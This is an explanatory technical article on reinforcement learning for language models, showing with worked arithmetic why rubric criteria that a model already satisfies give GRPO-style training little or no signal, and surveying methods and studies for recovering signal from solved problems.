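# Training signal from feedback criteria that a model already mostly satisfies

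## How a judgement on a response becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a checker scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage of training comes after pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, after fine-tuning on example conversations. Developers use it to improve a model at maths and programming, where a program can check the answer, and to shape tone, helpfulness and safety, where people or other models have to judge.

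The optimiser updates the model using differences between the scores of responses. A model that already meets a requirement nearly every time produces few responses that fail it, so training has few comparisons that could strengthen the behaviour. This is true of trivial requirements, such as putting the final answer in a box, and serious ones, such as refusing to help build a weapon. How much it matters depends on how a judgement is converted into an update, a calculation short enough to do by hand.

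### From a score to an update

The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training, or one whole sequence of actions when the model works with tools. A *criterion* is one thing a checker judges about the rollout, such as correctness, format or politeness. The checker may be a program that compares final answers or a language model that applies a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one prompt. Training combines the verdicts into a single number per rollout, the *reward*.

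The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the form that all *policy gradient* algorithms share. The change in the model's parameters is proportional to a number for how good the response was, multiplied by the direction in parameter space that makes that response more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

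Using the raw reward as that number works, but the updates are noisy. If every reward is positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and favours the better ones only by pushing them harder. Probabilities must sum to one, so equal pushes on all responses cancel out on average. Algorithms can therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the typical reward for the prompt, which removes much of the noise without changing the expected update. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the response did than usual.

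Given that cancellation, a criterion that the policy always satisfies contributes nothing to the expected update, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every response the policy could give. This holds whichever baseline the developers choose.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the baseline comes from the rollouts themselves. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced GRPO, drops that network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of response i is its reward, minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

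A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied the method to a much larger reasoning model, used 16. When the checker scores only the finished response, every token in it receives the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't identify which sentence earned the points.

### Eight answers to a medical question

For example, a user asks how much paracetamol to take for back pain. The policy samples eight answers, and a judge marks each one on three criteria worth one point each. All eight answers are polite, none states the maximum daily dose, and five ask which other medicines the user is taking.

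| Answers | Polite | States maximum dose | Asks about other medicines | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +0.77 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.29 |

The mean reward is 1.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives the advantages in the last column. Deleting politeness from the rubric lowers the rewards to 1 and 0 and the mean to 0.625, but the standard deviation and both advantages stay the same. Raising the weight of the maximum-dose criterion from 1 to 100 also has no effect on the advantages, because no response earned those points. Only the question about other medicines changes the model.

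*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents, writes the GRPO advantage in a way that makes the cancellation visible term by term:

A_i = Σ_j w_j (b_ij − p_j) / (W (σ + δ))

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, b_ij is 1 if response i passes it and 0 if not, and p_j is the share of the group that passes. W is the total weight, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bracket is 0 in every row for both politeness (1 − 1) and the maximum dose (0 − 0). For the other medicines, it is 0.375 in the five rows that pass and −0.625 in the three that fail.

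The weight of a constant criterion enters W, but *RuACT* (2026) shows that this rescales the deviations and their standard deviation equally, so changing the weight cannot make the criterion contribute to the training signal. In the paracetamol group, even the weight of the one criterion that varies has no effect. Multiplying it by five makes the gap between the two kinds of answer five times larger, but does the same to the standard deviation that the gap is divided by. Under GRPO, weights start to matter when at least two criteria vary within the same group and favour different answers.

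Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) name these states in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. A criterion is *saturated* when every rollout in the group passes it, *dead* when none does, and *mixed* when only some do. Each label applies to one criterion on one prompt under the current policy, so a criterion that is dead in the first week of training may be mixed in the second and saturated in the third.

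Their larger point is that a rubric weight expresses how much a criterion should count in a finished answer and also sets how much of the reward depends on that criterion during training, though the two need not match. For someone taking paracetamol, the maximum dose is probably the most important of the three items, since an overdose can destroy the liver, but it is also one of the two from which the policy currently learns nothing. Tyagi and colleagues show a similar item from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A user feels jittery after mixing cough syrup with energy drinks, and advice to seek medical evaluation for severe symptoms carries a weight of 9. The sample response doesn't give that advice. The weight doesn't show whether other rollouts would have passed, so it can't be used to predict what the model will learn. They found almost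 no correlation between human weights and how much the verdicts varied.

The cancellation depends on adding the criteria. *DeepSeek-R1* adds accuracy and format with equal weight. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and maths problems, multiplies them instead. A saturated format criterion then multiplies every reward by 1 and drops out as before, but one that every answer fails multiplies every reward by 0, which removes the accuracy signal too. If the three paracetamol criteria were multiplied, all eight answers would score zero, including the five that asked about other medicines.

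### What acts when the rewards are tied

Suppose that after some training all eight answers ask about other medicines. Every reward is now 2, so every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations set the advantage to zero in this case to avoid dividing by zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the GRPO update then vanishes. Such a group is a *silent group*. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that this happens whatever the tied reward is, so eight excellent answers and eight dreadful ones both produce a reward gradient of zero. Learned reward models give graded scores that seldom tie exactly, so the relevant quantity for them is the *reward variance*, meaning how much the reward differs between the responses the policy is likely to give. A theorem links the reward variance to the size of the gradient.

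A silent group, in which every response gets the same score, can still change the model through a penalty for drifting from an earlier version. Many training runs keep a frozen copy of that version, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of this *KL anchor*. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss, beside the advantage term, so it still applies when rewards are tied. Older methods subtract it from the reward, so responses with the same checker score usually still get different rewards because their penalties differ.

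The anchor pulls the policy towards whatever the reference model did, good or bad. If the reference was already polite, the anchor helps keep the policy polite through thousands of groups that produce no reward gradient. But if the policy learned its politeness during the current run, the anchor pulls it back towards rudeness, and once the politeness criterion is saturated, it produces no reward gradient to oppose that pull. At the first step of training, the policy and the reference are usually the same model, so the anchor has no effect.

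In practice, the KL penalty is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient β at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer protected habits lost before a replacement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that for domains such as mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. *Aryabhata 2* dropped the penalty because two models did not fit in the memory of the team's two processors. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now turn it off.

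Even with a non-zero β in the configuration file, the penalty may not pull the model towards the reference. Training code estimates the divergence from sampled text, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that the penalty's effect depends on which estimator the code uses and where it puts it. The simplest estimator is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled text. When placed in the loss, it has the same expected effect as no penalty, because its gradient pushes all responses equally and those pushes cancel on average. The estimator in *DeepSeekMath* does pull the model towards the reference, but the pull is biased, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* later corrected. Anyone who relies on the penalty to preserve a saturated norm should first check which estimator the code uses and where.

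### How a saturated criterion acts again

A criterion is saturated when every response in the group satisfies it, but eight responses is a small sample, and the model may still sometimes fail the criterion. *RuACT* took criteria that all eight responses from a 4-billion-parameter model had satisfied and sampled new responses to the same medical prompts. The new responses satisfied the criteria 98.25% of the time.

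Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that all G responses in a group receive the same verdict on a pass-or-fail criterion with pass rate p as p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 98.25% pass rate and eight responses, this is about 87%, so roughly one group in eight would still contain a failure. If the policy breaks a norm once in 100,000 responses, about one group of eight in 12,500 would contain a violation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 responses each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. At that violation rate, a run of this size would still produce about fifty violations if the prompts gave occasion for them, which maths questions mostly would not.

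When a failure does appear, it stands out. If correctness is the only criterion and seven of eight answers pass, the seven get an advantage of +0.38 each and the lone failure gets −2.65. (The size of the whole update is another matter, since it also depends on how few failures there are.)

Keeping a saturated criterion in the reward lets training penalise an answer that fails it. Suppose one of the five answers in the paracetamol group that ask about other medicines is rude. With politeness still in the rubric, the rude answer scores 1, the same as the three polite answers that failed to ask, and all four get an advantage of −1. The other four get +1. If the developers had removed politeness because it had stopped producing signal, the rude answer would have kept its advantage of +0.77, and training would have made rudeness more likely.

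Failures can also become more common while a criterion provides no training signal. Every token in a response shares one advantage, so rewarding the five answers that asked about other medicines also reinforces whatever else they have in common. If they happen to be curter than the other three, training makes the model curter, though the politeness verdicts may not change for some time. Once the model has drifted far enough for a rude answer to appear in a group, the politeness verdicts in that group differ, and the criterion starts to counteract the drift. This correction requires the criterion to stay in the reward, the judge to recognise the failure, and the prompts to elicit it.

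Real training runs often lack one of these. Some kinds of feedback may keep producing groups with both passes and failures long after a model mostly complies, while others may stop within a few hundred steps. When a few failures remain, it matters whether they are real, because a good answer that the judge wrongly fails in a group of eight, with the other seven passing, gets the same advantage of −2.65 as a true violation would. The hardest question is what happens to norms that produce no signal, especially safety rules that the model rarely breaks. Training on other things may weaken them, leave them unchanged or strengthen them, and which of these happens cannot be determined from the arithmetic of a single group.

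## Maths problems the model almost always solves

Maths with checkable answers is the simplest place to follow a criterion as it saturates. A program compares the final answer with a stored one and returns 1 or 0, so there is a single criterion and no judge whose taste could be disputed. Suppose a trained policy solves a certain problem 99 times in 100. In most groups sampled for that problem, every answer is correct and the group gives no training signal, but occasionally a group contains a failure. How much that failure changes the model depends on the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the popular variants of GRPO differ mainly in how they use that standard deviation.

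### The size of an update

If k of the G answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation, σ, is √(k(G−k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives each correct answer an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one an advantage of −√(k/(G−k)).

Write s for the direction in parameter space that makes a given answer more probable. GRPO multiplies each answer's s by its advantage and averages over the group. If s₊ is the average direction of the correct answers, their part of the update is

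(k/G) × √((G−k)/k) × s₊ = √(k(G−k))/G × s₊

The wrong answers, with average direction s₋, contribute the same coefficient with a minus sign. Together they give

update = √(k(G−k))/G × (s₊ − s₋) = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The bracket points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and the coefficient sets how strongly the model moves that way. The identity is exact for any group size, as long as rewards are pass or fail and the policy has not changed since it wrote the answers. It leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's clipping, which caps how much one batch can change a token's probability.

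It may look odd that GRPO divides by σ and ends up with an update proportional to σ. Without the division the coefficient would be σ², and dividing removes one of the two factors. Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the division out and so keeps σ². DAPO, another variant from 2025, divides as GRPO does but throws away every group in which σ is zero. For a group of eight, the coefficients are:

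| Correct answers | Advantage of each failure (GRPO) | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 6 | −1.73 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 7 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 0 | group discarded |

The penalty on each failure rises down the table, while the coefficient for the whole group falls. Under GRPO, a group with one failure moves the model about two-thirds as strongly as an evenly split group does. Under Dr. GRPO, it moves the model less than half as strongly.

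DAPO's filter, called dynamic sampling, discards groups whose answers all get the same reward, then samples more prompts until the batch is full again. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from a filter that uses less compute because it drops those groups and continues with a smaller batch. It reports that this second filter raised the performance at which training levelled off. Refilling the batch takes more sampling as problems become easier. On a problem with a 99% pass rate, the trainer needs on average about 13 groups of eight answers, or 104 answers, to find one group with a failure.

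A filter that discards groups whose answers all received the same reward loses those answers, and it can also switch off the KL penalty on those problems, along with the entropy bonus that some runs add to keep the policy's output varied. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats this as an advantage on hard problems, where these terms would otherwise update the policy without any signal from the reward. On solved problems, the same filter removes the only term that was keeping the policy's behaviour on them close to what it was earlier.

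### One failure among eight

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the −2.65 on a lone failure balances the +0.38 on each of the seven successes, and half of the total push falls on that one answer. The rarer the failure within the group, the larger its advantage in magnitude. In a group of 64 with one failure, that answer gets −7.9 and each of the 63 successes gets +0.13. Because the group has only one wrong answer, if that answer happened to be unusually long or to use an odd notation, training pushes down those features along with the mistake.

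Such groups are uncommon, however. At a pass rate of 0.99 with eight answers per group, the formula p^G + (1−p)^G gives a 92.3% chance that a group is silent. The other 7.7% of groups are mixed, and nearly all of those contain exactly one failure. The average coefficient over every group the policy might produce, counting silent groups as zero, is about 0.026, compared with 0.464 for a problem the policy solves half the time. The almost-solved problem therefore has about one-eighteenth of the expected weight, even though its failures get much larger advantages.

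The effect of almost-solved problems on the whole batch then depends on how many there are. Eighteen of them carry as much expected weight as one that the model solves half the time, so a handful among many unsolved problems has little effect, while a batch made up almost entirely of solved problems takes most of its signal from rare failures. Dynamic sampling keeps the 18-to-1 ratio, because it admits each problem in proportion to how often its groups are mixed, but it changes the total signal. If every problem has a 99% pass rate, refilling the batch gives about 13 times as many groups containing a failure, and nearly every update then consists of groups with a single failure.

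The optimiser has a similar effect. Most runs use Adam, which scales its steps by a running record of recent gradient sizes. Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that multiplying all gradients by a constant therefore leaves Adam's steps unchanged. If all the coefficients in a run shrink together, the model can keep changing at close to its old pace, even though each step is based on fewer failures.

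Larger groups narrow the gap between the two problems. With 64 answers per group, 47% of groups for the 99% problem are mixed, and its average coefficient rises to 0.067, about one-seventh of the coin-flip figure. Bay and Yearick calculate that a coin-flip problem needs 11 answers to reach 95% of the update an unlimited group would give, while a problem with a pass rate of 95% or 5% needs 69.

### Three ways to pass 99% of the time

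So far p has been the pass rate on one problem, but developers usually look at an average over many. An average of 99% can come from very different policies:

| What lies behind an average of 99% | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 | Average GRPO coefficient, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem fails 1% of the time | 7.7% | 47% | 0.026 |
| 2% of problems fail half the time, the rest never | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.009 |
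| 1% of problems always fail, the rest never | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the model fails occasionally on every problem, the failures are probably slips, such as a dropped minus sign. Any problem in the dataset can then provide training signal, but each does so rarely, so larger groups of attempts help a great deal.

When the failures are concentrated in 2% of the problems, fewer groups provide a training signal, but those groups are the most useful for learning. A typical one has four successes and four failures, so each failure gets an advantage of about −1 and no single answer has an outsized effect. Larger groups would add almost nothing, because these problems already produce both successes and failures in 99% of groups. Sampling these problems more often would help more.

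In the last row, no group gives GRPO a training signal, although one problem in a hundred is still unsolved. The policy may lack some knowledge it needs for these problems, or the stored answers may be wrong, in which case it is better to have no signal. The same arithmetic applies to prompts that invite harmful help, where a refusal counts as the correct answer. There it matters a good deal whether a 1% violation rate is spread thinly across many prompts or comes from a few that always elicit a violation.

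### What the division changes on real problems

Pass rates in real datasets are far from uniform. Bay and Yearick apply their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 competition and textbook problems that lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. With eight answers per group, 44% of groups would be silent, meaning that the answers are all right or all wrong. Even with 64 answers, 17% would be. These figures describe one fixed model, and the silent share rises as a policy improves. In the authors' simulation of training, which represented the policy on each of 6,000 problems by a single adjustable number, the silent share climbed towards one as the policy came to solve more problems every time.

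Dividing by σ shifts training signal toward problems the model almost always or almost never solves. In the same data, in the limit of very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the total weight without the division and 24.7% with it. The share going to problems of medium difficulty falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. Liu and colleagues called this the difficulty bias and removed the division because of it.

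The bias also appears in the objective that training maximises. Without the division, that objective is the pass rate p, so an improvement of one percentage point counts the same everywhere. With the division and large groups, it is 2·arcsin(√p), which is steep near 0 and 1, so going from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. This extra weight seems to help training keep working on rare failures.

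The effect is much smaller at the group sizes people use. With eight answers, the extreme share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the problems that would gain most from the division usually produce no training signal. The division also treats very easy and very hard problems alike. In the simulation, its visible benefit was on the hard problems. GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. DAPO was the fastest but sampled 3.5 times as many answers.

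### Whether the extra weight helps

Giving more weight to rare failures is useful if they are real failures. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language-model agents, prove a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the gradient for one prompt. The mean squared error is at least

(1/G) × (checker noise / reward variance) × (average squared length of s)

Checker noise is the variance in reward across repeated scorings of the same answer. A program that compares final answers gives the same verdict each time, so the noise and the bound are both zero, and the bound provides no argument against amplification.

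Random errors in the checker's verdicts add proportionally more noise to the reward when the model almost always solves a problem. Suppose the checker gets 1% of verdicts wrong. Noise makes up 4% of the reward variance on a problem with a true pass rate of 50%, but 51% on a problem with a true pass rate of 99%. Out of 10,000 answers to the easier problem, 100 are wrong and the checker fails 99 of them. It also fails 99 of the 9,900 correct answers, so half of the failing verdicts are mistakes. Dividing each prompt's signal by the standard deviation of its rewards does harm by giving unreliable prompts a larger share of the batch. It doesn't make the estimate for any one prompt less reliable, because it scales that prompt's signal and noise by the same factor.

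Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that randomly flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts did little damage. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from training with the exact checker. But accuracy started at 18% and reached 44% with the exact checker, and in that range wrong answers vastly outnumber correct answers marked wrong. Random errors would probably do more damage in a run that started at 99%, judging by the counting above.

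Experiments have given conflicting results on whether dividing by each group's own standard deviation improves accuracy. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compared this with dividing every group by one shared value, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. Per-group division scored 1.1 points higher on easy GSM8K problems (97.2% against 96.1%), 1.8 higher on hard ones and 2.6 higher on problems from the MATH dataset. The gain was smallest on the easy problems, where accuracy had the least room to rise. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested the division on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given ones. It found that the division cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60, while a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better with it (0.86 against 0.84). In Hou's runs, Dr. GRPO, which omits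 the division, scored higher on both seeds, but by margins no larger than the difference between seeds.

*Part I* (2025) compared common reinforcement-learning tricks and found that when almost all answers were correct, σ became very small and dividing by it inflated the advantages. Removing the division made training more stable. That ablation used a baseline computed over the whole batch, though, so the result doesn't transfer directly to baselines computed for each group. In a group of eight pass-or-fail rewards, σ is either zero or at least 0.33, and rewards differ only when some answers pass and others fail. With graded rewards, σ has no such minimum, so if eight answers score between 0.970 and 0.972, GRPO scales those differences into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers.

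In an extreme example, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained an agent that received an additional, finely graded reward for its predictions. The agent's success rate fell to 0% with the division and reached 51.6% without it, about the same as the 52.6% for an agent trained with neither the division nor the extra reward. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 0%.

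A different objection is that GRPO penalises rare failures too little. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look only at mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. The observed pass rate in a mixed group of eight can't exceed 7/8, even if the true rate is 0.99. At that true rate, a lone failure gets an advantage of −0.875 instead of −0.99, and each success gets +0.125 instead of +0.01, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. For any true pass rate above 7/8, GRPO penalises failures too little and rewards successes too much in these groups.

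The excess in the mixed groups matters less than it seems, because the silent groups, in which successes get zero instead of +0.01, offset it. Averaged over all groups, correct and incorrect answers both receive seven-eighths of their true advantage, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate. Yang and colleagues themselves say that the baseline is unbiased when the average includes silent groups.

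Dividing by σ doesn't fix the problem, as has been proved for correct answers. For failures, the gap is larger. With the true mean and standard deviation, a failure at a 99% pass rate would get a normalised score of about −9.9, but a single failure gets only −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.9 in a group of 64. Dividing by σ is known for amplifying rare failures, but small groups give them less weight than the true mean and standard deviation would.

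Their remedy keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy and uses it to increase the penalty for failures on easy problems and the reward for successes on hard ones. With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. On one benchmark split by difficulty, scores on the hard problems rose by 3.4 points. Scores on the easy and medium problems showed no clear change, so there was no visible benefit on easy problems from penalising rare failures more heavily.

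Several teams have removed almost-solved problems from training. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains by contrasting good and bad answers, did better when it used only problems on which at least half the answers were wrong than when it only skipped silent groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that dropping problems with a pass rate of 0.9 or more from later passes through the data raised final performance. Wang and colleagues trained separate agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each using one quarter of the prompts at every step. The agent that used the prompts with the highest reward variance solved 21.1% of puzzles, and the one that used the lowest solved 11.0%. With GRPO, filtering by variance improved results by 9 points on Sokoban but worsened them by 3 points on FrozenLake, a navigation game.

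The evidence therefore suggests that sampling answers to problems the policy still gets wrong fairly often raises average accuracy more than sampling answers to problems it almost always solves. But average accuracy is a poor measure of rare failures. Cutting errors on solved problems from 1% to 0.1% adds less than a point to a benchmark score, yet it would matter a lot to a developer who needs a very low failure rate.

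### Telling a finished run from a starved one

As more groups of attempts get identical rewards and so give no training signal, the reward curve flattens. Developers then have to decide whether the policy has mastered the material in the data or has run out of problems it can learn from, and they can't tell from the average reward. Suppose it levels off at 60%. If every problem has a 60% pass rate, 98% of groups of eight attempts contain both correct and incorrect answers, so there is plenty left to learn from and something else must be causing the plateau. If the policy always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, no group contains both, and further training on rewards is pointless.

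The loss is no better a guide. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on problems it could not solve and, separately, on easy ones. The reward part of the loss stayed at zero on the unsolvable problems and dropped to zero on the easy ones once accuracy reached 100%. On the unsolvable problems, the KL term alone kept changing the model, and the model's shortest responses became much shorter.

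Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends logging the share of silent groups from the first step, with all-correct and all-wrong groups counted separately. In a finished run, nearly all the silent groups are all-correct. A run whose problems are too hard for the model has many all-wrong groups and few mixed ones, and needs easier problems or a stronger starting model. In one of Verma's early runs, the task was beyond the model, so every group was all-wrong and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps.

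A high silent share can also mislead in the opposite direction. When a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on hard competition maths, 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had already written the order to stop the run. Every answer in those steps was wrong, but the model was learning steadily from the rest. Training can still work when mixed groups are a minority, as long as they keep arriving.

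With no worked examples in its prompt, Hou's model solved 0.08% of problems. At that rate, 99.4% of groups would have been all wrong, and a run of 200 steps would have produced about 40 groups out of 6,400 that provided a training signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the solve rate to 18.3% before any training, and the share of groups with both right and wrong answers to about 80%.

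The log needs averaging over many steps. Hou used 32 groups per step, and the number of answers in mixed groups went from 184 to 144 out of 256 between the start and end of one run, and from 112 to 168 in another that differed only in its random seed. Neither change is strong evidence of a trend. Recording how many failures the mixed groups contain also helps. When the model averages 99%, about 96% of mixed groups of eight have exactly one failure if it slips occasionally on every problem, but only about 3% do if the failures come from a few half-solved problems.

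A single step can easily miss very rare failures. At a pass rate of 99.9% on every problem, about three-quarters of steps with 32 groups of eight would contain no failures. Developers can detect failures that rare by pooling the verdicts on each problem over many steps, but only while those problems remain in the data. *ReNCE* permanently removes a problem once its pass rate exceeds 0.8. If later training worsens the policy's performance on the removed problems, neither the reward nor the log of silent groups will show the decline, and developers will find out only if they set some of those problems aside for testing.

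## Making solved problems useful again

Developers can drop solved problems as long as they have harder ones to replace them. But new problems with reliable answers are expensive to write, and as a model improves, more of the existing ones stop providing training signal. Two research teams have therefore tried to get signal from problems that a model already solves. One has the model write wrong answers on purpose, and the other restarts the model partway through a mistake it once made.

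### Wrong answers on purpose

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, sampled eight answers to each problem in the MATH training set and kept only the problems where all eight were correct, which left about 4,300. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on only these problems, with groups of eight answers per problem, and tried to restore a training signal at four places in the GRPO pipeline.

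At the data level, they reworded the problems or added irrelevant information so that the model might make mistakes. At the rollout level, they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, or replaced two of the eight answers with deliberately wrong ones. At the reward level, they added a graded score to the pass-or-fail verdict, either from a reward model or from a language model that rated the reasoning or how much an answer differed from the others. At the advantage level, they left the answers and verdicts unchanged and used a method they call zero-padding, which adds zeros to the list of rewards before computing its mean and standard deviation.

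The model produces the wrong answers when the problem is followed by an instruction to pick a subtle, plausible misconception, follow it consistently without mentioning it, and finish with an incorrect answer. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

| Place | Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
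| – | Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Data | Irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Data | Reworded problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Rollout | Higher temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Rollout | Deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Reward | Reward-model score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Reward | Rating of the reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Reward | Rating of diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Advantage | Two added zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
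| Advantage | Three added zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in maths, general reasoning and instruction following. Using deliberately wrong answers gave the highest score on both models. The team repeated the comparison on the smaller model with three random seeds, and this method scored 32.04 against 29.38 for plain GRPO, a gap several times larger than the variation between seeds.

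On the larger model, training with wrong answers averaged 0.1 points lower than plain GRPO across the four maths benchmarks. The whole gain came from the other four benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, plain GRPO reduced the score from 38.9 to 31.3, while training with wrong answers brought it to 40.4. So part of the benefit on this model was avoiding damage that plain GRPO did outside maths. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose only from 24.97 to 25.63.

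Making answers more varied did not reliably help. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group of answers by picking each next word at random, with equal probability, from the model's few most likely options. Training this way on the whole MATH set raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME competition to 41.7, compared with 26.6 with GRPO. When Yang and colleagues applied the method only to solved problems, the same model scored 10.7 there, compared with 27.4 with GRPO.

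### A larger gradient without more information

Zero-padding is the most useful control in the experiment. If eight answers are correct and the trainer adds k zeros to their rewards, every answer gets the same positive advantage:

A = √(k(7 + k) / (8(8 + k)))

This is 0.47 for two zeros and 0.58 for three. With three zeros, training therefore reinforces each correct answer about as much as it does in a group with two deliberately wrong answers, but there are no wrong answers for it to make less likely.

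On the 4-billion-parameter model, the average was 32.90 with two zeros and 35.87 with three. The team also tried one zero, eight zeros and a random number. None of the five versions matched plain GRPO, and three left the model worse than before training.

If a model always solves a problem, padding adds only noise, because equal pushes on all the answers it could give cancel on average. Training makes the solutions it happened to sample more likely and other correct ones less likely. Plain GRPO skips groups in which every answer is correct, but with padding, the noise from these groups probably takes up part of every step.

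The smaller model is an exception, since padding with three zeros scored 30.70, above all three of its GRPO runs. A uniform push can be informative if the model still sometimes fails the problem. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that a uniform push on an all-correct group moves the model, on average, in the direction that raises the log of the pass rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems that it initially solved 30–50% of the time. Adding invented rewards only to all-correct groups raised its accuracy on a MATH test set from 58.6% to 60.8%, though the standard deviation across seeds was about 1.5 points.

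The size of the invented contrast also matters. Two zeros lower the group's mean reward to 0.8, so the trainer treats each success as if the model solved the problem 80% of the time. That may be about right for a problem the model has partly learned. But if the model solves the problem 99% of the time, each success should be only 0.01 above the mean, and the zeros put it 0.2 above, twenty times as far.

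Training on a real difference in reward between answers can still make a model worse. Yang and colleagues also made failures by replacing only the final answer in correct solutions. The rewards then differed just as they did with deliberately wrong answers, but the trained models averaged 27.70 and 33.38, below the untrained models. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so training made the sound reasoning less likely along with the false final answer. The method works only if the failing answer differs from the passing ones in a way the model should learn from.

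### Why plain GRPO improved at all

Plain GRPO raised the larger model's average by three points and its AIME 2025 score from 13.1 to 27.4. This suggests that some of the training problems were not already solved, since GRPO should have almost nothing to learn from solved problems.

The training signal most likely came from occasional failures on the selected problems. The researchers chose these problems before training, using only eight samples, which can miss such failures. If the problems had a typical pass rate of 98%, about 19 groups in each batch of 128 would contain a failure, and Adam would scale up the small gradient these failures produced. The KL penalty can't explain the gain, because it pulls the model back towards its state before training.

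Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in an extreme case, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem, copied to fill the batch. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its average on six test benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Each step sampled the problem 1,024 times, so even a failure rate of one in a thousand would have supplied about one failure per step. When they removed loss terms one at a time, they found that most of the total gain came from the reward-driven part of the loss. Without a bonus for varied output, however, the model improved little after it had mastered the problem. Some of the improvement came from better answer formatting.

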